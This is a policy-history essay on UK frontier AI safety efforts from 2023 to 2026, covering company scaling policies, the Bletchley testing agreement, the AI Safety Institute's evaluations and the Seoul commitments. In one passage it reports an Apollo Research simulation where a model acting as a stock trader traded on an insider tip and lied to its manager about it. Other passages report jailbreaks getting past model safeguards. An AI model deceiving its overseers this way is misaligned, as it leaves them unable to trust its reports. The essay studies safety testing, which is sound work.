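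OpenAI first called its policy a Risk-Informed Development Policy. It avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model can become much more capable without much increase in scale, for example through better algorithms. It then renamed the policy the Preparedness Framework. A later copy of OpenAI's answer uses the new name but keeps the October date, so the company seems to have edited the text after the summit.

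OpenAI had one capability threshold in operation. Any model above it needed approval before release from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft. The board did not review the earlier decision to train a model.

Microsoft's answer described the same board. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up its procedures in 2021 and had used them to review several frontier models, including GPT-4. Neither company disclosed the level of capability that triggered a review. The catalogue, by contrast, recommended agreeing in advance on specific safeguards for models that crossed a threshold. For the rest, Microsoft referred the government to OpenAI's unfinished policy. It also supported licensing for developers of highly capable models, which went further than anything the government had proposed.

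Google DeepMind gave the most detailed plan of the companies that had no policy yet. It was considering a range of risk categories, each with recommended safeguards, and explained how a model would move through them:

1. Before training, the company would predict the model's performance from similar models, add a margin for error and assign it a category.
2. During training, it would check that the model was not doing much better than predicted. Models in some categories would already have safeguards at this stage.
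3. After training, it would apply the safeguards for the assigned category. A team that wanted to relax them would have to take its case to an expert committee.

The last step is a good design, because the safeguards stay in place unless evidence shows the model does not need them. But Google DeepMind was only exploring the idea. It did not define the boundaries between the categories, and it thought the models of the time were unlikely to need such methods. It already had a council of senior leaders that could recommend whether a project should continue, but it did not say what the council would have to see before recommending a halt.

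Amazon did not answer the question about stopping. It compared the risk from its Titan models with the risk from a malicious person who had only the internet, and concluded that Titan added none. Amazon could have made this comparison a threshold by saying how much added risk would be too much, but it instead listed problems for researchers to solve, such as how to define a "capability" and how capabilities relate to risk.

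In its section on capability scaling, Meta cited its "deep experience" of building AI responsibly, its White House commitments and the documents it had published with Llama 2, its latest language model. It gave no condition for stopping. Meta had tested whether Llama 2 could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported that the findings were marginal and that it had dealt with them. It did not say what finding would have kept it from releasing the model's weights.

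The table compares the six companies in the press release.

| Company | Threshold | Test | Safeguard tied to the threshold | Readiness to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, based on dangerous abilities | Yes, at set intervals | Yes, for each safety level | Yes |
| OpenAI | For release only, level undisclosed | Planned for several kinds of risk | Planned, no details | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Same threshold as OpenAI | Joint review before release | None specified | Not stated |
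| Google DeepMind | Risk categories under consideration | In development | Under consideration | No set condition |
| Amazon | None | Red teaming and threat modelling | None | Not stated |
| Meta | None | Red teaming, with no stated limit | None | Not stated |

Only Anthropic had a full answer to the question of when it would be unsafe to continue.

### How outsiders graded the answers

The government published the answers without grading them, and two groups of outsiders did so within days.

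Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues assessed how closely each company's answers matched the 42 practices in the catalogue. Their team of 15 included academics, specialists in AI regulation, forecasters and technical researchers. For each practice, a company received two points if it met the practice, one if it might have met it and none if it did not, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score. The team awarded an A for 90% or more, a lower grade for each ten percentage points below that, and an F for anything under 50%.

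No company got an A. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most points on capability scaling because none had published a policy on it. The reviewers noted that OpenAI had not yet made clear whether it would set thresholds in advance, add safeguards at each one or prepare to pause. They called publishing these policies a particular priority.

The main weakness of their method is that the companies had answered a different set of questions. DSIT asked about nine broad subjects, and Anthropic replied three weeks before the catalogue came out. For example, no company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data, but the only hint of this practice in the questions Amazon reprinted is the word "audit" in a heading. DSIT showed the companies the catalogue before publishing it, so some may have had time to adjust their answers. The objection matters less for capability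 scaling, since the government had asked directly when a company would stop.

The reviewers also gave every practice the same weight. A company that failed all seven practices on capability scaling and met the other 35 would have scored 83%, more than Anthropic's 82%. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a company had thresholds. Small differences also mean little, since OpenAI was only one point out of 84 behind the two companies just above it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues published their spreadsheet so that readers could try other scores.

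On a quick reading, Nate Soares of MIRI judged that none of the policies was minimally adequate, because each meant imposing huge and unnecessary risks on civilisation. He would have given all the companies an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He thought Anthropic and OpenAI met a much lower standard, that of at least paying lip service to many of the right ideas.

Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely, added a ranking of his own.

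| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Soares | Gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% (B) | 1st | Joint 1st |
| OpenAI | 74% (C) | 2nd | Joint 1st |
| Google DeepMind | 75% (C) | 3rd | 3rd |
| Microsoft | 75% (C) | 4th | 4th |
| Amazon | 58% (E) | 5th | 5th |
| Meta | 48% (F) | 6th | 6th |

All three ranked Anthropic first or joint first, and Amazon and Meta last. They differ most over OpenAI. The Cambridge-led team marked it down for not having published its policy. Gray credited it for admitting that nobody knew how to supervise AI systems much smarter than people and for setting a deadline to solve the problem, although he thought the plan was wildly unrealistic.

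Soares would have failed any company that continued to build more capable models, so his overall grade is of little use for comparing the answers. His ranking is more informative, but he based it on a skim of the answers and on what he already knew about the companies, and he gave no scores that another reader could check. He also ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind until Gray persuaded him to reverse them, yet his published text still describes Microsoft as closer to meeting the lower standard.

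Gray criticized Microsoft partly for never mentioning biological risks, but the company had said that independent experts would test its own highly capable models for dangerous abilities related to biosecurity. His criticism of Google DeepMind was better founded. The government had asked how companies monitored for misuse, but when Google DeepMind discussed its monitoring of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, it estimated how much users had benefited.

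Gray also questioned grading such documents at all, because there is little to judge unless a company resists the questions or says something obviously foolish. For example, he doubted that it mattered whether a company offered up to $15,000 or up to $20,000 to people who report flaws. He thought a useful assessment would have to include companies' track records and other statements. Soares proposed that panels of independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company was creating, so that governments would not have to take the companies' word for it.

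### Whether the request hastened company frameworks

Companies published documents in response to the request, though much of the content predated it. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), the blog post that accompanied its answer, describes the answer as an update on its safety policies and practices. In the answer, Microsoft marked which of its July commitments belonged under each of the government's headings. Meta reminded the government several times that it had signed the White House commitments. Google DeepMind told Donelan that many of her questions were about processes it already used across the company, and that others were about practices it was still building or exploring.

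Any effect of the government's request would be easiest to see in what companies published on capability scaling, because the July commitments did not cover that topic and companies had less existing material to reuse.

Anthropic's policy cannot be credited to the request. It appeared in the same month as Donelan's letter, and a company is unlikely to write and approve such a policy in under three weeks. ARC Evals had also been drafting standards since the spring. At most, the letter or the approaching summit affected when the policy was published.

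OpenAI announced its plans for a safety policy on 26 October, in an answer written for the summit, and published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would rate a model's risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical. OpenAI also set up a Safety Advisory Group, with a fast-track process for emergencies. The October answer had not included the thresholds or the rule for stopping development.

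OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents the framework as progress on the commitments made at the UK's Bletchley summit and at the 2024 summit in Seoul. But OpenAI published the update more than a year after the Bletchley summit and ahead of another one, when it had an obvious interest in describing existing work as fulfilling its commitments. In May 2024, OpenAI had similarly said that the Seoul commitments matched steps it had already taken.

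OpenAI's statements in October 2023 suggest that it had other reasons for writing the framework. It said the framework would draw on lessons from the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4. It also explained why its policy was not a responsible scaling policy, which suggests that it had Anthropic's example in mind. OpenAI's own experience and its competition with Anthropic explain the framework at least as well as a letter from a British minister. The summit probably determined when OpenAI announced its plans, but there is little evidence that the framework's existence depended on the summit.

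Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, seven months after answering the government's request, and was the third company to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary. The framework defines levels of capability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm and sets out an approach to reducing the risk at each level. It resembles the company's plan of October 2023, when it was considering guidelines that would match test results to safeguards. The government's request made that plan public early, but the company described it as work already under way.

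In later statements, Google DeepMind did not credit the 2023 request for its framework. On 20 May 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) listed the Bletchley Declaration, the new safety institutes and an international scientific report as results of the summit, but not the company policies. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) linked an updated framework to the Seoul commitments rather than to the 2023 request. The clearest trace of the UK's work is a phrase the company's safety researchers used in October 2024, when they wrote that the framework broadly followed "the approach of responsible capability scaling", DSIT's name for the approach (Google DeepMind (2024)). They cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as examples.

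Donelan had asked companies to share any policy they had, in draft or in force, so a company without one could comply by describing something else. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft show this limit of the request most clearly. All three answered it, but none of them could have had a framework before May 2024, when Google DeepMind became only the third company to adopt one. Also that month, sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish such policies. According to METR, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had all done so by December 2025. METR's list of twelve companies with published policies does not include Inflection.

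## The Bletchley testing agreement and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2023, companies published policies describing how they tested their own models. On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that governments would test the models too. City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported that in his closing speech he called this a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear that day whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

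### What the participants agreed

The UK government published the agreement as a short chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries, the European Union and nine AI companies took part (the statement lists ten companies because it counts Google and Google DeepMind separately). Seven of the nine had made the White House commitments in July. The other two were Mistral, a French developer of open models, and Elon Musk's xAI.

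| Who | Wording | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | "recognised the importance" | Governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models |
| All participants | "announced a shared objective" | Supporting public trust in AI safety, at first through more testing and research |
| Developers | "have responsibility" | Devising and running safety tests, and reducing risks |
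| Governments | "recognise their increasing role" | Seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries |
| Governments | "plan, depending on their circumstances" | Investing in public testing |
| Governments | "will plan to" | Sharing results where this is safe, and working towards common methods and standards |

The participants agreed that frontier models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, but no company committed to giving a government access to a model. They did not settle how long a test would last, which version of a model the testers would get, or what would happen if the testers found something dangerous. They also left out thresholds and pauses, both of which DSIT had recommended to most of the same companies six days earlier.

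Each government accepted responsibility for ensuring that outsiders evaluated models developed in its own country, which for most of these companies was the United States. Other governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed on their territory. The statement did not entitle the UK to test an American model before its release, a limit that became important in 2026.

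In the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, ministers described the outcome more boldly, as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models were safe. Sunak said that until then only the companies had tested new models, but ARC had tested GPT-4 before its release. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei welcomed the new AI Safety Institute in the press release, but neither promised it a model. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was more cautious, saying voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

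Matt Clifford made the strongest claim about the agreement, telling the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that the nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford referred her to the statement and said it committed them to provide access "consistent with pre-deployment testing for extreme risks for national security", but the published statement contains no such promise.

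*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published alongside the summit, suggests that access was still unsettled. It notes that companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, but says only that officials would seek the same for the institute. Clifford may have been describing an understanding reached during the session, or the June pledge, which officials were still turning into formal agreements. He accepted that the agreement was not binding and told Butler that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

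Officials continued to describe the agreement in different ways. Hogarth wrote on 5 February in *Third progress report* (2024) that nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Four days later, his institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AISI, 2024) said that countries and companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating" on tests, which is closer to the agreement's text.

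Clifford also gave MPs a reason to doubt that voluntary testing would last. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant competitor with a similar chatbot, but that each month it spent testing its next model would be a month without customers. He meant this as an argument for involving the state, but the same pressure also gives a company a reason to allow government testers as little time as possible.

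### Why China was outside the session

China attended the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on AI risks, but it was not part of the testing session. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, asked whether China had refused to sign up. Clifford said there had been no disagreement, because the UK had always intended to hold that session only with like-minded countries. Sunak chaired the testing session while Donelan chaired a parallel meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, where China backed the "State of the Science" report.

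Clifford said the tests would be "quite intrusive", so the UK wanted partners with similar values and a long history of security cooperation. He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none in China.

The security argument is the stronger of these. Keeping markets separate does not contain a model whose weights anyone can download, and Clifford named open models as one of the big unanswered questions from the summit. He hoped that Chinese and Western testing standards would converge, but thought the two were unlikely ever to come under the same regime.

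### The access the UK asked for

Stephen Metcalfe, another MP, asked whether a model might learn from the government's tests and so help a bad actor. Clifford said that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next. The access agreements also included "logging-free access", which meant a company would not use the testers' inputs in any future version of its model. This protection matters more for a state tester than for most others, because a detailed question about a weapon can reveal what the government knows.

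The UK's general principle was that testers should get a model in whatever form the public would get it. If the company planned to offer a chatbot, the government should be able to test the model through a chatbot. If customers could fine-tune the model, testers should be able to as well, and if the company planned to publish the weights, testers would need the full model. Clifford called this a minimum and said many companies would think it did not go far enough. The UK was not asking for weights at that stage because the companies concerned were not releasing them to the public.

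This was less access than DSIT had just recommended in its catalogue, which advised companies to let external evaluators fine-tune models and test versions without safeguards. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model could explain it without the safeguard. Access to the public version is therefore suited to judging a product on the day of its release, but it leaves more doubt about what the underlying model can do.

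But the narrower request was easier for companies to accept and created no extra copies of the weights for someone to steal. It also let testers examine the filters around a model as well as the model itself.

Some companies later gave more access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI had deep non-public access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent when it tested their safeguards, including to versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made fixes in response. Clifford's 2023 terms would not have guaranteed such access.

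### An institute that does not approve models

DSIT gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information. It took over the Taskforce's research team. Policy teams in DSIT took over the Taskforce's other work, which was finding public-sector uses for AI and building UK capability.

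The government promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show that it still needed the money. Emran Mian told MPs that the original £100 million covered two financial years, so the annual amount must have been less than £100 million, but neither he nor the founding paper gave the figure.

DSIT said that AISI was not a regulator, would not determine government regulation, would not declare any system safe, and was not responsible for release decisions. DSIT defined an evaluation as a way to understand a system better, and said it was not a pass/fail test or a condition for deployment.

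There were good reasons for the institute to begin this way. Its methods were immature, and a government certificate based on them could have given the public false confidence. Companies may also share more with a tester that cannot punish them. However, a company could receive an alarming result and release the model anyway. DSIT wrote that it was developing processes for companies to respond to the institute's findings and act on risks that governments identified, but it did not describe the processes.

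By February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long tests would take and what would happen if AISI found risks, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. No policy prevented the companies from releasing a model that AISI had found to be risky.

### What decides when the government tests a model

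AISI did not have the capacity to test every model. In February 2024 it said it chose models based on how likely they were to have harmful abilities, which it estimated using information such as training compute, and on how widely available they would be. It did not publish a compute threshold for testing.

AISI later explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models of the day. This standard rises each time a company releases a better model. AISI acknowledged that it could miss dangerous systems that did not meet the standard.

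The UK's first milestone for AISI was to have its tests ready for the next generation of models, some of which companies expected to deploy in 2024. The institute then aimed to test models before deployment gave many more people access to them, and to monitor them afterwards.

The catalogue had recommended that companies test during training as well, and AISI agreed that a more sophisticated approach would cover a model's whole lifecycle. That approach would include tests when a model in training became more capable than the previous best model, when a company added a tool such as web search, and when outsiders discovered a better way to use an existing model.

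Thresholds did not determine what happened after a test either, as AISI had only begun to identify capability thresholds. It first had to work out how an ability, such as writing a certain kind of code, could lead to a particular harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. It hoped eventually to attach a set of tests to each threshold and decide beforehand which results would count as crossing it. In the catalogue, DSIT had already asked companies to do the same.

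In the meantime, a worrying result triggered more testing. AISI was piloting three tiers:

- *Light:* automated tests across many subjects. The whole process, including checks and a report, takes one or two weeks.
- *Standard:* testers work by hand to get the best performance from the model and look for new ways around its safeguards. They do this when the light tests suggest a relevant increase in ability, and need one or two weeks.
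- *Elevated:* full expert red teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people. AISI reserves these tests, which can take several weeks, for large jumps in ability or concerning findings at the standard tier.

Testing a model that needed all three tiers could take AISI more than a month. A company that gives access only a week before release therefore largely determines how deeply AISI can test the model, whatever the first results are. The automated tests could also miss a dangerous ability, and the later tiers would then never begin. AISI called this an open scientific question.

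The United States has since tied government access to a threshold, at least on paper. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a 2026 executive order that provides for the US government to see "covered models" before anyone else. The arrangement is nominally voluntary. A classified threshold determines which models are covered, so outsiders cannot check whether it is set in the right place.

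### The first published results

In February 2024 AISI published some of the research behind the Taskforce's summit demonstrations, with figures that Clifford had not given MPs. In the test of career advice, researchers described to the model the same teenager, interested in French and history, with either affluent or less affluent parents. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent, in which case it usually suggested becoming a historian. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but this was a single example.

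Other results concerned misuse and autonomy. Language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In a simulation by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader for a struggling company received an insider tip and traded on it 70% of the time, although it had been told that insider trading was illegal. It also often lied to its manager about having the tip. Trail of Bits found a limited number of tasks in which a model might help a novice carry out a cyberattack, but it relied on experts' judgement and did not measure how novices performed without a model. AISI said the work was meant to show policymakers the state of the field, not to present robust evaluations.

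AISI ran its first published testing exercise in April 2024, on models already available to the public. It covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards. AISI (2024) reported that May that the models answered more than 600 unpublished, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. The models struggled in some other areas. AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) said their safeguards failed against even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

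AISI marks open-ended answers automatically. Subject experts write a guide to what a good answer must contain, a second language model grades the answers against it, and researchers compare its grades with those of human experts. This makes it practical to test many models on hundreds of questions.

Answering questions about biology is only part of making a weapon, so the PhD comparison is less alarming than it sounds. AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. An uplift study is a more direct method. One group attempts a task with a model, while another uses only existing tools such as internet search. If the first group does much better, the model has helped. Such studies are slow, and researchers have to find tasks that are informative without being harmful.

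The result on safeguards has fewer such problems, because a tester who gets a forbidden answer has demonstrated the weakness. But the developers had already decided to release these models, so none of the April results could affect that decision.

### Reports that companies withheld models in 2024

AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models from leading companies before deployment. That spring, *Politico* reported that most of them were not cooperating. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with AISI before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to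 implement".

AISI gave a more favourable account in May. It reported "real engagement" from the leading companies and confirmed that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, but did not name the model. The *Financial Times* had reported in February that AISI had access to Google's Gemini Ultra before release, so both accounts could be true if that was the model AISI meant. But six months after the summit, AISI's evidence of engagement was a single tested model.

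Whether the other companies had broken a promise depends on which promise is meant. They had not promised access in the November statement. According to Sunak, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised it in June 2023, but only loosely, as "early or priority access". Sources also differ on which companies made a commitment before the summit. Sunak had named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to pre-release access. With no published contract, AISI could not point to a term that a company had breached.

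Cooperation improved later that year, partly because of the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, as Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported. The British and American institutes had already agreed to work together. In November they published results from parallel tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first pre-deployment results they had shared, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Anthropic had already released the model in October. The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, according to AISI.

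### A new name in 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

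Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Hogarth agreed, saying it had focused on security from the start, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. That is true of most of its testing, but the founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the first subjects for evaluation. After the renaming, a test like the class bias one Clifford described to MPs would have been outside the institute's stated focus.

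On the same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. A separate unit in DSIT ran the partnership, but the department now had a commercial interest in good relations with a company whose models its institute tested.

### Mythos, Astra and access through Washington

AISI's tests had become much harder by 2026. The agent that METR showed at Bletchley in 2023 could research a phishing victim and draft a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up the account to send it from. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

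Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, and three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so it mattered more that the model could finish at all.

AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos to the public because it feared people would use the model to exploit security flaws. AISI's test gave others independent evidence for that concern, but it did not cause the restriction.

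AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The spokesperson was responding to news that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, although it had reportedly given access to comparable American organisations.

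The *Financial Times* called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, but if *Politico*'s 2024 report was right, Anthropic had already released Claude 3 without a British test. Withholding the model still reversed more recent practice, and the explanation was now partly political. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of a Commons committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

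Later that month *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official who said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, all launched on 22 September.

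In October Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of American policy that Narayan had reportedly lobbied for. He did not present the change as permanent. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology", he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." The institute's access still depended on voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

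Commentators drew different lessons from the dispute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any UK strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because the US government increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the loss affected more than Britain, since AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, saw the institute's dependence on companies volunteering their models as the problem, and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

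The October reversal is evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation, since the UK regained access within weeks. But it did so through diplomacy with the American government, which was not a party to the individual access agreements that British officials negotiated with companies in 2023.

### Testing without a statute

Sunak's government chose not to legislate. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include one. When Tracey Crouch asked why, Mian said the government had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed.

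His answer fits the white paper's sector-by-sector approach but not frontier models, which the white paper had treated as a gap between regulators. Mian acknowledged that the gap had been "on the safety side" and said this was why the government was investing in the ability to test. But having excellent researchers would not give AISI the right to see a model.

According to a UK Parliament transcript, MPs asked Donelan whether to expect a bill that session. She said no, and cited the summit's voluntary "landmark agreement around pre-deployment testing" as one of the things the government was doing instead.

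By late 2026 that case had lost support in Parliament. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the UK's protections, including the lack of legal powers to access models and stop unsafe development.

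MPs on the committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next session of Parliament. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would provide the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the requirements. The regulator could demand independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release.

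This would connect the thresholds to the state's testing for the first time. Under the 2023 arrangements, companies choose their own thresholds and judge whether their models have reached them. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs found that companies applied different safety thresholds. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator would also preserve some of the benefits of its original design, because its researchers would not have to decide on penalties.

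A British law would not remove the dependence on Washington. Parliament could ban a company from selling a model in the UK until AISI had tested it. If the American government refused to let the company share the model, the company would have to delay its British launch or stay out of the market. That could protect people in the UK from some uses of the model, but it would not stop an attacker elsewhere from using it against them. It would also deny British businesses a product that their competitors could buy. The threat of losing British sales might persuade a company to lobby for permission, but it is hard to know how much that would matter in a dispute over national security.

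Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described the government in October as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI developed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

On 30 November he told senior MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of the four principles he proposed was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers were managing the risks. For the time being, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports, but they could still decline.

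## The Seoul commitments and what became of the thresholds

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk. Seven months earlier, DSIT had listed thresholds as one of several optional practices, and only Anthropic had responded with a full policy. Amazon and Meta, which had named no thresholds in 2023, agreed in Seoul to publish some. So did Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

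The UK and South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, announced the promise as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. It was voluntary, but each company without a safety framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Bengio welcomed the promise in the same press release but said that regulation would have to accompany it. When a reporter asked DSIT when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

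### What changed between the menu and the promise

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. They cover much the same topics as the catalogue's chapter on capability scaling.

| Subject | Catalogue, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | Before development and before deployment | Before deployment, and before and during training "as appropriate" |
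| Testing a threshold | Observers with the same information would agree on the result | It "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached it |
| Early warning | Lower buffer thresholds that trigger action | Monitoring how close a model is to a threshold |
| Safeguards | Specific ones, agreed in advance for each threshold | An account of how the company will identify and apply them |
| Stopping | Preparations to pause | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold |
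| Telling governments | Notice when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment | More detailed information for home governments, "as appropriate" |
| Outside checks | Ways to verify that the company follows its policy | An explanation of how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |

In Seoul, the companies went further than DSIT's catalogue, which had recommended only that they prepare to pause. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough. But each company would choose its own thresholds and judge whether the remaining risk was below them.

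The companies promised less on safeguards. If a company names its safeguards in advance, anyone can later check whether it put them in place. The Seoul wording instead let a company meet the commitment by describing how it would choose safeguards once it needed them, which weakens the "then" part of an if-then commitment.

The Seoul text drops the notice to governments and the UK government's requests for incident reports and for a justification before training runs, leaving only a general commitment to share information. It does specify who should receive the information, which DSIT had left open. The recipient is a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, that is the United States, so the UK had helped to secure a promise under which the most important information would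 go to the US government.

The text also required companies to explain how they had decided on their thresholds, give examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk, and publish their reasons if they later changed their approach. They could define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of its risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use it. DSIT had wavered between defining them by risk and by capability.

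### Whose text the companies signed

The clearest sign of British drafting is the definition of frontier AI, which repeats the catalogue's almost word for word. Donelan, whose department published the catalogue, was still technology secretary and co-chaired the ministers' meeting in Seoul. But the press release does not name the officials who drafted the commitments or mention the catalogue. It says the commitments build on the Bletchley agreements, the White House commitments and the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for AI developers.

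Before the numbered paragraphs, the companies also affirm a list of "current best practices", which includes red teaming, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content. The drafters probably worked from the eight White House commitments of July 2023, which the list matches. The list includes the promise to use AI on the world's greatest challenges, which DSIT had left out of the catalogue, and omits the catalogue's processes on monitoring misuse and auditing training data.

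The paragraphs on thresholds have at least two possible sources. In their history of UK AI policy, Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR found in August 2024 that those three frameworks already contained the elements of the first four paragraphs: risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards, and a process for a model that reaches a threshold. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said in the press release that the commitments promoted practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

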